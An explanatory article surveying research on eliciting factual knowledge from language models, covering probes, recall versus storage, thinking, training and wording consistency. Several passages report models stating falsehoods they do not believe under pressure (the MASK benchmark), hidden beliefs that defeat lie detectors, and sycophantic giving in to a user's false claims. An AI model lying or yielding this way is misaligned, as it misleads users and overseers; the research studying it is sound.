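# Reliable Elicitation of Factual Knowledge from Language Models and Its Uses in Science and Oversight

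## What does it mean for a language model to know a fact?

A language model is a program that predicts text. It is trained on an enormous amount of writing, and much of what that writing reports about the world ends up stored in the numbers that make up the program. Researchers call this stored information parametric knowledge, to distinguish it from text that a user supplies in the prompt or a search tool fetches. Elicitation is any procedure that gets a model to reveal what it knows or lets an observer read it. The simplest procedure is to ask a question, but this often fails. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model can correctly say that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk and still name the wrong band when asked this question.

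### From prompt to answer

The model cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. As Herrmann and Levinstein explain in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), each layer moves information from earlier tokens to later ones and then runs each token's list through a small neural network. Only the last token's list, as it leaves the last layer, determines the prediction. So if the prompt is "The band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk was", anything the model has stored about the Boardwalk must reach the list for "was" before it can affect the answer.

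The model uses that final list to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. Suppose there were only three possible tokens, with scores of 3 for "Oasis", 2 for "Blur" and 0 for "banana". The exponentials are about 20.1, 7.4 and 1, so the probabilities are roughly 0.71, 0.26 and 0.035. The surrounding software picks a token, adds it to the prompt and runs the computation again. If it picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, this model will answer "Blur" about one time in four, even though what it has stored hasn't changed.

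The weights are numbers that are set during training and stay fixed from one prompt to the next. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token of a real passage, and the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Later training commonly uses people's ratings of the model's answers, which Herrmann and Levinstein say makes models better at "telling users what they want to hear". Activations are temporary numbers that the model computes while processing a particular prompt, including the lists that pass from layer to layer.

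A model's weights and activations aren't labeled with what they represent, so researchers train probes to interpret the activations. A probe is a small classifier, separate from the model, that takes only activations as input, not the sentence. To build a probe for truth, a researcher feeds the model many statements already known to be true or false, records the activations at some layer, and trains the probe to distinguish the true statements from the false ones. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a coefficient and adds up the results. Herrmann and Levinstein compare using a probe to inferring from a brain scan alone whether a person believes the claim they are thinking about. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information that separates true statements from false ones, but not that the model uses this information when it answers.

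AUROC is the usual measure of how well a probe, or any other score, separates true from false. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a probe scores four statements as follows.

| Statement | True? | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk | Yes | 0.9 |
| Blur played its first gig at the Boardwalk | No | 0.6 |
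| The Boardwalk hosted the first Oasis gig | Yes | 0.5 |
| The Boardwalk hosted the first Blur gig | No | 0.2 |

Two true and two false statements make four pairs of one true and one false statement. The true statement scores higher in three of them (0.9 against 0.6, 0.9 against 0.2, 0.5 against 0.2) and lower in one (0.5 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing every score by ten would leave it at 0.75, although nobody could then read the scores as probabilities of truth.

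### Models as knowledge bases

The idea of treating a language model as a store of facts took hold in 2019. Machine-readable facts were then mostly stored in knowledge bases, databases of triples such as (Dante, born-in, Florence) that take a lot of work to build. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel et al., 2019) turned such triples into sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___", and counted a fact as known if the model ranked the right word first. The best model tested, Google's BERT-large with 340 million weights, got 32.3% of about 34,000 Wikidata facts right. This was close to the 33.8% scored by a conventional extraction system that had been given sentences stating those facts.

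That was a surprising result for a model that nobody had trained to answer questions, but always guessing the most common answer for each type of fact would have scored 22%. Some of BERT's success may therefore reflect which birthplaces are common rather than knowledge about Dante. Petroni and colleagues warned that the model might have learned only which words tend to occur together.

They also pointed out that they had tried only one wording for each type of fact, and that other wordings sometimes worked better, so their scores were a lower bound on what the models knew. A single wording can also overstate what a model knows. In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019), Kassner and Schütze inserted negations into the same test sentences, or put a misleading word in front, as in "Talk? Birds can ___". Their subtitle, *Birds Can Talk, But Cannot Fly*, illustrates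 the errors they were looking for. One correct completion is therefore an unreliable test of whether a model knows a fact.

### Three reasons for a wrong answer

Suppose a model answers the Boardwalk question with "Blur". The model may never have stored the fact, either because its training text lacked it or because the model was too small to retain it. In that case, asking the question differently won't help. The remedies are more training, a larger model, or a search tool.

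Alternatively, the weights may hold the fact but the question fails to bring it out. A sign of this is that the model produces "Oasis" under some other condition, such as when it continues the encyclopedia passage where the fact originally appeared. Researchers have not always classified such failures the same way. *Survey on Factuality in Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, and classifies this as a reasoning error. Calderon and colleagues treat such reversals as failures of recall, because models recognise the right answer in a multiple-choice list just as well when the question is reversed. The diagnosis matters because a better prompt or more time to think is worth trying when recall fails, but not when the knowledge is missing.

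The remaining possibility is that the model can recall the fact but states something else. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *The MASK Benchmark*. They asked a model about a fact several times in neutral terms and took a consistent answer as its belief. They also put the same fact into a prompt that gave the model a reason to misstate it, such as a request for a press statement, and counted a lie whenever the statement contradicted the belief. The early-2025 models they tested lied in 27% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 63% (Grok 2) of cases. Models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but lied somewhat more often.

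The test shows only that a model could produce the right answer in a neutral conversation. We have to infer that it also recalled the answer in the pressured one, though models often admitted the falsehood when the researchers asked them afterwards. The word "lie" also depends on the design of the prompts, because Ren and colleagues built the intent to mislead into the scenarios and did not check for it separately.

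### What elicitation has to deliver

The procedure should be accurate, which here means it should yield "Oasis". It should also do so consistently, whether the question starts from the band or the club, and whether or not the user seems to expect another name. Consistency alone is easy to achieve, since a model that always answers "Blur" is consistent. Because no procedure is always right, it should also provide a usable signal of when the answer is wrong. That signal can matter more than extra accuracy. If a model gets 60 answers in 100 right and reliably flags the other 40, its user has 60 facts to build on. With a model that gets 80 right but flags nothing, the user can't tell which 20 answers are false.

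An answer is accurate if it matches the world. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes this from honesty. A truthful system says only what is true, while an honest system says only what it believes. Suppose the correct answer to a question about the Boardwalk is "Oasis". A model whose weights associate the Boardwalk with Blur, and which answers "Blur", is honest but wrong. A model that has Oasis stored and believes it, but answers "Blur" to please a Blur fan, is neither truthful nor honest. A model that believes "Blur" but says "Oasis" because the user wants to hear it gives a true answer dishonestly.

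Evans and colleagues preferred truthfulness to honesty as a public standard because an evaluator can check a statement against the world without settling what it means for a machine to believe something. They also saw that if developers rewarded honesty alone, a system with strong incentives to say false things could come to believe them and then pass every honesty check. But checking truthfulness requires someone who can find out the truth. Where nobody can, the best remaining option may be to get the model to report what it believes, which again raises the question of what it means for a machine to believe something.

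### Do models believe anything?

Murray Shanahan makes the classic sceptical case in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), where he distinguishes the bare model from the chat system around it. He argues that the bare model only predicts sequences. It may assign a high probability to "Burundi" after "The country to the south of Rwanda is", but this is no more knowledge of geography than predicting "little" after "Twinkle, twinkle" is knowledge of some fact about twinkling. A simple chatbot does little better, because it cannot check its answers against the world. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) goes further, arguing that training rewards a model throughout for predicting tokens, so if it has any beliefs, they are about the statistics of tokens.

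Herrmann and Levinstein think this argument confuses what a system's training rewards with how the system succeeds. Evolution selected for reproduction, yet humans track the truth in some domains because doing so helped them reproduce. A model might likewise represent truth because that helps it predict text. Downes, Forber and Grzankowski, in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024), add that anyone who insists the model merely predicts tokens could equally insist that it merely does linear algebra, since tokens are not a natural place for the reduction to stop. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) notes that people ascribe beliefs to animals without supposing that those beliefs are just like human ones. None of these arguments depends on models being conscious.

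These replies show that a model could have beliefs. Whether a particular model does is an empirical question, and the evidence is mixed. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 16 differently framed prompts about each of 500 cases in three domains, for example whether a patient probably had kidney disease, whether to order a test, and whether to accept a bet on the result. They inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, from some of the responses and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the responses correctly 80 to 95% of the time, on a measure that generalises AUROC. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. In two models examined more closely, about half the variation in the probability stated for a given case depended on which reasoning text the model happened to generate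 first, so a belief may be a property of a particular conversation as much as of the model's weights.

In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tried to talk models from October 2025 and February 2026 out of basic facts, and found lines of conversation that led to a reversal or a suspension of judgement. Some of the older models affirmed that the Earth is flat, while the newer ones often held out longer. The study shows that such conversations exist, but not how common they are. Its results make a problem described in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) more pressing. When a model that only converses contradicts itself, it is not obvious what would show which statement it believes, whereas with a person or an animal, one can watch what they do.

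Philosophers and computer scientists are divided on whether language models know things, partly because they define "know" differently. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, surveyed 105 people, mostly from these two fields. Of the philosophers, 54% said that language models do not know things and 11% said that they do. Of the computer scientists, 31% said they do not and 34% said they do. The answer can depend entirely on the definition. In a small demonstration, Llama 3 8B answered that platypuses are mammals, that platypuses lay eggs, and that mammals do not lay eggs. It doesn't know that platypuses are mammals if knowledge forbids any contradiction among beliefs, but it does if knowledge requires only mostly correct predictions about relevant matters.

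Most experimenters define knowledge, for working purposes, by what a model can reliably do. Calderon and colleagues count a fact as encoded if the model can reproduce it in something like its original context, and as known if the model answers correctly across wordings and directions. A sceptic can accept this definition without conceding much. Shanahan was always willing to say that a model "encodes" knowledge, as an encyclopedia does. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he explained that he was concerned with how words are used, and that "belief" becomes more apt as systems gain vision, tools and bodies. But the behavioural definition cannot distinguish a model that lacks a fact from one that conceals it in every test, which is a large part of why researchers also look at activations.

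### Why scientists and overseers want elicitation

Evans and colleagues note that scientists build on statements that others have made and that they can trust. Models have absorbed more of the literature than any person could read. But when a researcher asks a model for candidates for an experiment and elicitation fails, the researcher either wastes a test on a confident error or misses a relevant finding that the model has stored but does not recall.

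Overseers, the people responsible for keeping AI systems in check, worry instead that a model's explanations may not reveal why it made a decision. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that interviews job applicants and gives plausible justifications for its recommendations, even though race or gender drove the choice. As models become more capable, their claims also become harder to check directly; Evans and colleagues compare the human evaluator to a hunter-gatherer who must judge whether birds evolved from dinosaurs. A reliable way to tell what a model believes would let overseers audit it before release, monitor it in use and investigate when something went wrong. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors with those uses in mind. When a prompt told the model to lie, all four worked better on more capable models. But the detectors that relied on activations or output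 probabilities did much worse on models trained to hold hidden beliefs, and Cooney concluded that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

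## How much of what a model has stored can it recall?

A wrong answer looks the same whether the model never stored the fact or stored it and failed to recall it. Calderon and colleagues built a benchmark, WikiProfile, that distinguishes these cases using only a model's answers, so it also works on commercial models whose weights are secret. The strongest models of late 2025 had stored nearly all the Wikipedia facts in the benchmark, and most of their errors were failures of recall.

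### The WikiProfile test

The benchmark has 2,150 facts with ten questions about each. One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. Two of the ten questions test whether the model has encoded this. In the first, the model receives the Wikipedia passage up to the words "along with bassist" and has to continue it. In the second, it receives the same passage followed by a question asking for the bassist's name. Models have probably read this passage in training, so seeing it again gives them the best chance of reproducing what they stored.

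Four more questions test recall without the passage. Two ask for the bassist who formed Love and Money, once in wording close to Wikipedia's and once as a person might type it. The other two reverse the question and ask which band Bobby Paterson formed with three members of Friends Again. The last four questions are multiple-choice versions of these four and test whether the model recognises the answer.

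Calderon and colleagues asked 13 models every question eight times with thinking and eight times without. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the roughly 4.5 million answers, and GPT-5 agreed with its grades on 98.2% of a sample. A model passes a question if more than half of its gradable answers are correct. A fact is encoded if the model passes at least one of the two questions with the passage. This test always uses the answers given without thinking. A fact is known only if the model passes all four recall questions.

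These two definitions sort every fact into one of five profiles. Suppose a model completes the passage with "Bobby Paterson". If it also passes all four recall questions without thinking, the profile is direct recall. If it names the wrong band when the question is reversed, but gets everything right with thinking, the profile is recall with thinking. If thinking doesn't help, the profile is recall failure. If the model can neither complete the passage nor answer the questions, the profile is encoding failure. Occasionally, a model that can't complete the passage passes the recall questions after thinking, which Calderon and colleagues call inference without encoding. The model may have worked out the answer from other facts or guessed correctly, or the passage may have failed to bring out something the model had stored.

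### What the models had stored

The table gives the percentage of facts in each profile for five of the models. It includes the versions of Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, with 27 billion and 1 billion weights.

| Model | Direct recall | Recall only with thinking | Recall failure | Encoding failure | Inference without encoding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
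| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 | 0.5 |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had encoded 95 to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, however, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26% of all the facts despite having encoded them, and GPT-5 failed to recall 34%. Thinking cut both figures to 11 or 12%. GPT-5.2, though newer, had encoded less than GPT-5 and recalled less of what it had encoded. In the Gemma family, larger models had encoded far more facts, but recall didn't increase as much, so the share of facts encoded but not recalled rose from 13% in the smallest model to 32% in the largest.

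Some of the gap between storage and recall comes from the definitions. A fact counts as encoded after one success out of two, but counts as known only after four out of four. The thresholds differ because a single success shows that the fact is stored, whereas reliable knowledge shouldn't depend on how someone asks. Of the facts GPT-5 had encoded, it passed both direct questions for 83%, both reversed questions for 74%, and all four for only about 65%. Someone who asked only the direct questions, which follow Wikipedia's order, would see about half as many failures.

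The passage may also let a model guess the fact. If a text says that an airline is based in Johannesburg, a model can add "South Africa" without having memorised where the airline is based. Calderon and colleagues used this example when instructing the model that selected the facts to reject such cases. They also switched thinking off so that models couldn't reason their way to an answer. A large model can still combine clues without writing out its reasoning, so 95 to 98% may be a little too high. Any overestimate is probably small, because easy guesses would also have helped the smallest Gemma model, which completed only 14% of the facts.

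### Rare facts and reversed questions

Recall fails more often for obscure facts. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-visited and most-visited fifths of their Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the obscure facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it could directly recall 63% of the obscure ones and 85% of the popular ones. Earlier researchers mostly attributed errors about obscure facts to limited storage. That still seems right for small models, whose encoding rates also drop sharply for obscure facts. Page views only roughly indicate how often a fact appears in training text, and Calderon and colleagues expect that a better measure would show a stronger pattern.

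Reversed questions are also harder, which researchers call the reversal curse. Calderon and colleagues attribute this to recall alone because models recognise the reversed answers in multiple-choice lists, but that doesn't quite follow. When the question names the bassist and the list includes "Love and Money", the model has both names, so it can use the link it learned from the band to its bassist without needing one from the bassist to the band.

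Other research suggests that the second link is often missing. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared training methods that reduce the reversal curse. These methods worked only when training explicitly required the model to predict the name that the reversed question asks for. The models' activations were consistent with two separate entries for each fact, one per direction, and showed little sign of a single entry that worked in both. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reached a compatible result with controlled training data. Models that had seen facts in both orders answered direct and reversed questions almost equally well, so their earlier failures didn't come from not understanding how to invert a relation.

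The same problem may extend beyond reversal. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports that models store the same fact separately for different kinds of task, based on experiments that disabled parts of models such as Gemma 2 9B. If so, a model could have a fact encoded in a form it can use to continue an article but not to answer a question. Some of what WikiProfile counts as failed recall would then be a failure to store the fact in the form the question needs. The 26% and 34% above would still be correct measurements of behaviour, but a better prompt might not fix these failures.

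### Why thinking helps

Thinking helps most where direct recall is weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of encoded facts by 20 percentage points for obscure facts and 11 for popular ones. It also reduced GPT-5's gap between direct and reversed questions from 9 points to 2. Among models trained to think before answering, Calderon and colleagues found that thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts a model had encoded but could not recall directly. For facts the model had not encoded, the figure was below 20%.

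This is odd because the questions, such as who played bass in Love and Money, require no reasoning. The models trained to think gave the right answer more consistently when they did so. This suggests that thinking does not just make their answers more varied, which would make one of the eight more likely to be right by luck but would also make the models less consistent. The luck explanation does fit the Gemma models, which had no such training and were simply told to reason step by step. They became more likely to be right at least once but less likely to be right nearly every time. The benefit may therefore depend on training, although the two groups of models differ in many other ways.

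*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) examined why thinking helps models recall facts. It used models in which a user can switch thinking on or off, so the stored knowledge stays the same. One of its two test sets was SimpleQA-Verified, which contains 1,000 questions from a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, a set of short, deliberately difficult factual questions. About 90% of the 1,000 questions ask for a single fact. Thinking helped no more on the complex questions than on the simple ones, but there were too few complex questions to draw a firm conclusion.

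They also counted how often at least one of up to 100 answers was right. Thinking raised this figure too, nearly doubling it for the open model Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified. So thinking brings out answers that the model would almost never give without it, as well as making likely answers more likely. This fits earlier evidence that models fail to recall some stored facts even after very many tries.

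Gekhman and colleagues replaced the thinking text of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the phrase "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified rose from 0.206 without thinking to 0.262 with the filler. Using the phrase only once helped less, so switching the model into its thinking mode doesn't explain the whole gain. The filler probably helps because every extra token passes through all the layers and later tokens can use the results, so the model does more computation before it answers. When asked in what year the National Inventors Hall of Fame inducted Mary Engle Pennington, the model answered 2019 without thinking and 2018, the correct year, with the filler. More filler helped up to about 2,000 tokens, after which performance declined.

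Filler never matched real thinking, so the content must matter too. The thinking text for these questions mostly lists candidate answers and related facts, and seldom contains logical steps. Gekhman and colleagues extracted those facts, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the model with thinking turned off. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model had first answered "Jitari Malla". Its thinking text listed all ten kings. When given that list without the statement about the tenth king, it correctly named Birendra. When given filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

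On both test sets, the facts clearly helped more than filler of equal length, and they recovered most of the improvement from thinking when the model had many tries. The filter removed only statements that linked the answer to the question, so the answer could still appear elsewhere in the list. For single answers, the facts may matter less than the researchers' summary suggests. With ordinary thinking, the model averaged 27.9% on SimpleQA-Verified in a later experiment, not far above the 26.2% it reached with filler.

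### When thinking leads the model astray

The model generates the related facts itself, so they can be false. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 100 thinking texts for each question and used a model with web search to check every fact in them. On SimpleQA-Verified, the final answer was right 41% of the time when all the facts were correct and 26% of the time when at least one was false. On the second test set, which uses simple question templates, the rates were 71% and 32%.

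Much of this difference arises because hard questions lead to both false facts and wrong answers. The difference was smaller, but still present, between thinking texts for the same question. Even this doesn't prove that the false fact caused the wrong answer, because reasoning that had already gone wrong may have led to both.

Keeping only the thinking texts whose facts were all verified as true would have raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3%. This filter is of limited use for answering questions, because anyone who can check the intermediate facts with a search engine could look up the answer instead. Gekhman and colleagues suggest using the checks in training, to reward models for using true facts in their thinking.

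Thinking can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, compared Qwen3-8B's answers to trivia questions with and without thinking. Thinking corrected the answer on 11.7% of the questions and spoiled it on 7.5%, a net gain of about four points. For example, the model correctly said without thinking that Australia administers Christmas Island, but when it thought first, it confused the island with British territories and answered "the United Kingdom". Models from 1.7 to 32 billion weights showed similar proportions. Some of these changes would probably happen between any two runs, because the model picks its words partly at random.

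### Training models to recall

If the right answer is in the weights, training might make it easier to recall. Yang, Zang and colleagues (*Beyond Reasoning*, 2026) tried this with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a question many times and training makes the successful attempts more probable. They trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion weights to answer without reasoning first, and rewarded them only for being correct. They also removed every test question about a fact that appeared in the training questions, so the models couldn't have learned the test answers during training.

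Reinforcement learning raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, from 30% to 46%. It raised the score of a model with 72 billion weights from 35% to 50% on the same test. Across three models and three sets of questions, scores rose by about 27% in relative terms. Ordinary training on the correct answers did not improve Llama's score on Natural Questions, and prompting models to reason step by step helped less than reinforcement learning did.

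To find out where the gains came from, Yang and colleagues drew 128 answers to each question from the untrained models. Training fixed about 52% of the errors on questions where the right answer appeared 9 to 16 times among the 128, and still fixed 6 to 13% where it never appeared. With 256 tries at each question, the untrained models did nearly as well as the trained ones. Training therefore seems mainly to have turned answers the models already gave occasionally into their top answers. Some of the 6 to 13% may be better guesswork, since a question that asks for a year, for example, has a limited number of plausible answers.

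The most useful training questions were those the models had never answered correctly in 128 tries. They made up about 18% of the training data, but training on them alone produced 83% of the full gain. During training, the models occasionally produced a correct answer to one of these questions, and the reward then made that answer more common.

Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, rewarded correct answers too, but let the model think before answering. GPT-OSS-20B improved from 60% to 70% on the trivia set used for training and from 31% to 35% on Natural Questions. Its thinking grew only slightly longer and didn't look any better to a human reader. Often the model reached the right answer sooner. Ma and Hewitt also found that existing models don't think about factual questions as well as they could. Adding "think step-by-step" to the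 prompt raised GPT-5.2's score on Natural Questions from 57.0% to 58.1%.

Neither method helped much on the difficult questions in SimpleQA. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 5.4% to 4.7%, and GPT-OSS-20B's change from 3.5% to 4.1% could be due to chance. Yang and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning has almost nothing to reward when a model is almost never right. Models of this size also probably never stored many of these facts.

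Wang and colleagues report more success with a method that compares thinking with direct answers. For each training question, the model makes six attempts with thinking and two without, and training scores each attempt against the average of all eight. Training therefore discourages thinking when it does worse than answering directly. Qwen3-8B's score on SimpleQA-Verified rose from 4.6% to 9.0%. Its score on the full SimpleQA, from which the verified questions come, rose only from 5.0% to 5.8%, so the doubling needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

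### Facts that few people write about

Wikipedia is probably the easiest place to find facts that models have stored, because developers value it as training text. WikiProfile also draws on the opening summaries of Wikipedia pages and leaves out facts that change over time. The 95 to 98% figure is therefore weak evidence about knowledge that appears in only a few documents.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models about stock prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models did best on stock prices, which many sources repeat, and worst on lottery numbers, which hardly anyone mentions after the draw. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score half the time. It was better at checking scores, accepting the true score 80% of the time and rejecting an altered one 88% of the time.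 Two people who disagree about a score would therefore do better to have the model check both versions than to ask it for the score. If its errors on the two checks are independent, it will accept only the true score about 70% of the time and only the false one about 2% of the time.

More reasoning effort didn't help the models produce the right scores or numbers. This need not contradict the WikiProfile results. A lottery draw has few related facts that could lead a model to it, and the model may never have stored it. Davidson and colleagues had no equivalent of the Wikipedia passage, so they couldn't tell which facts the models had never stored and which they had stored but failed to recall.

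Their second experiment suggests that the line between the two isn't sharp. They taught open models invented facts, such as a cure for a made-up disease, and tested the models throughout training. The models learned to recognise a correct statement before they could produce the answer. When training then moved on to unrelated facts, they lost recall before recognition. A model that recognises a fact but can't recall it may therefore have learned it weakly, in which case more exposure would help.

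Much specialist knowledge is probably more like the basketball scores than like Wikipedia's opening paragraphs. Researchers could test this directly with WikiProfile, because Calderon and colleagues designed its question-writing procedure to work on other collections of text. Profiling one leading model on the Wikipedia version costs about $500.

Questions with many answers are harder still. *ListQA* (2026) tests whether models can give complete lists, scoring both how many of the listed items are correct and how many of the correct items are listed. Its complex questions also require details about each item. With thinking switched on, only Gemini 3.1 Pro scored above 50% on the complex questions, by a small margin, and most models scored below 30%. Thinking consistently improved scores more on simple lists than on complex ones.

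## Does a model give the same answer when the question or the conversation changes?

A model's score on a set of questions depends partly on their wording. Some wordings give away part of the answer. *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs* (Wu, Khan and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier experiment on the positions people had held, in which "x is elected y" worked better than "x has the position of y". The word "elected" rules out jobs such as professor.

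Some wordings of a question hide what a model knows or make it look better informed than it is. *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Model Knowledge* (Wang, Haddow and colleagues, 2023) tested 12 open models on 931 facts about which country a place is in. Vicuna 7B got 73% right when asked a question, but only 35% when it had to complete a sentence. BLOOMZ 1.1B rejected 99.9% of false statements about the same places, but it accepted only 0.1% of the true ones, so it was answering "False" to almost everything.

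### Measuring consistency across wordings

The obvious remedy is to ask the question in several wordings and compare the answers. Suppose three models each answer ten wordings of the question about the Boardwalk club. A simple measure of each model's consistency is the share of its 45 pairs of answers that match.

| Model | Answers | Correct | Matching pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Blur 10 times | 0 of 10 | 45 of 45 |
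| B | Oasis 6 times, Blur 3 times, Pulp once | 6 of 10 | 18 of 45 |
| C | Oasis 10 times | 10 of 10 | 45 of 45 |

Consistency and accuracy have to be reported together, because a model can be perfectly consistent and always wrong. Another model might be right more often than not but still give a wrong answer 40% of the time. *RoParQ* (2025) scores consistency alone. It takes the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across three paraphrases of each question, averages this over the questions, and reports the negative base-2 logarithm. Halving the average spread adds one point. A model that was wrong every time would have no spread, so its score would be infinite.

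Averages over many questions can also hide inconsistency. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded questions from SimpleQA and from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions. They discarded paraphrases whose meaning had shifted and removed the randomness from the models' choice of words, so that only the wording could change an answer. GPT-4.1 got 38.3% of the SimpleQA questions right with the original wording, and 38.4% when scored by its most common result across the wordings. The two results differed on 14% of the questions, but the gains and losses almost cancelled out.

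These figures are based on only three grades: correct, incorrect and not attempted. Two different wrong answers therefore count as the same result, while a switch from a wrong answer to "I don't know" counts as a change. This matters most for weak models. Qwen 3 1.7B got about 1% of SimpleQA right but had mixed results on 47% of the questions, so it was mostly switching between wrong answers and no answer.

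Faghih and colleagues also counted the questions a model got right in at least one wording and those it got right in every wording. Model B above passes the looser test but fails the stricter one. In some cases, a model's score on the looser test was 30 percentage points higher than its ordinary score. The researchers interpret the difference as knowledge that the original wording did not elicit, though some of it must be luck, since every extra wording gives the model another chance to guess. Larger Qwen 3 models and models that reasoned before answering were more consistent, but neither size nor reasoning eliminated the inconsistency. The newest models in the study date from 2025.

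Having the model reword the question is of limited use. When Faghih and colleagues told seven models to write paraphrases before answering, six got more SimpleQA questions right. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose only from 9% to 12%, while its wrong answers rose from 40% to 68%, so the paraphrases had mainly made it more willing to answer. GPT-4.1 improved slightly, from 39.4% to 41.8%, with almost no increase in errors.

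### Two earlier methods

Counting answers misses changes in probability that are too small to alter the model's top choice. In 2023, Wang and colleagues proposed a measure called MONITOR that detects them. To test the fact that Cunter is in Switzerland, the researchers first put the right answer in front of the question, as in "Switzerland. Which country is the location of Cunter?", and record the probability the model gives to "Switzerland". In their illustration, this probability is 0.4893. Under another prompt it is 0.0145, so the distance between the two is 0.4748.

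MONITOR averages these distances over several wordings without the hint, and separately over prompts that begin with a misleading country, such as "England." It combines the two averages and their interaction with equal weights, then divides by the average probability under the hinted prompts. A lower score means a more reliable model. The misleading prompts cut Vicuna 7B's accuracy from 73% to 17%.

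MONITOR can count a missing fact as sensitivity to wording. A model that never stored the fact can copy "Switzerland" from the hint, then give it a low probability once the hint is gone. MONITOR's scores also had a correlation of 0.85 with average accuracy, so it may add little to an accuracy test that uses several wordings. And it needs the model's output probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) avoids the need for them by asking each question 20 times with varied wording and using the frequency of each answer to estimate its probability.

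Wu and colleagues removed the question altogether. To test whether a model knew Einstein's birth year, they gave it "Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901 Einstein" and let it continue. The model had to infer from the examples that the numbers were birth years. Across four open models, this method extracted 61% of the facts, compared with 45% for prompts that people had written. When the models only had to rank 100 possible answers, the advantage shrank from 16 points to 7 (78% against 71%). Much of the original gain therefore came from showing the models what an answer should look like.

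The examples have to be correct. Given four scientists with their true birth years, Llama 2 7B correctly continued "Peter Grünberg" with 1939. When most of the years were wrong, it answered 2007. The method therefore works only for facts that come in lists of the same kind, and only when the questioner already knows many of the entries. Wu and colleagues extracted fewer facts from models after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. Those models may have retained the facts but become worse at continuing bare lists. For newer models, the Wikipedia passages that Calderon and colleagues used serve the same purpose without a list.

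### When the user insists on a false answer

A model can also change its answer because the user disagrees, even if the user offers no evidence. Researchers call this sycophancy. *Knowledge After Collapse* (Dutta, Patil and Bajaj, 2026) studied what happens after a model has given in, using a procedure called Knowledge Answer Divergence.

The researchers ask a model 1,500 factual questions, each in two wordings, and keep only the questions it gets right both times. A scripted user then argues for one false answer for up to four turns, first contradicting the model, then claiming to be certain, then insisting again, and finally citing a trusted reference. As soon as the model adopts the false answer, the researchers save the conversation and run each test as a separate continuation from that point, so that no test can affect another.

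In one case, Llama 3.2 3B agreed with a user who insisted that Archduke Franz Ferdinand was assassinated in Belgrade, although it could give the correct answer, Sarajevo. When asked again in the same conversation, it mentioned Sarajevo but didn't commit to an answer. In a new conversation, it confidently answered Sarajevo.

To find out which part of the history mattered, Dutta and colleagues edited 46 conversations in which this model had given in. Each edited version ended with the same request for the model to answer from its own knowledge and disregard any prior claims.

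| What remained in the conversation | Correct answers out of 46 |
| --- | --- |
| Everything, including the pressure and the false answer | 16 |
| The original question and the model's correct answer | 32 |
| The original question and a neutral acknowledgement | 42 |
| Nothing | 41 |

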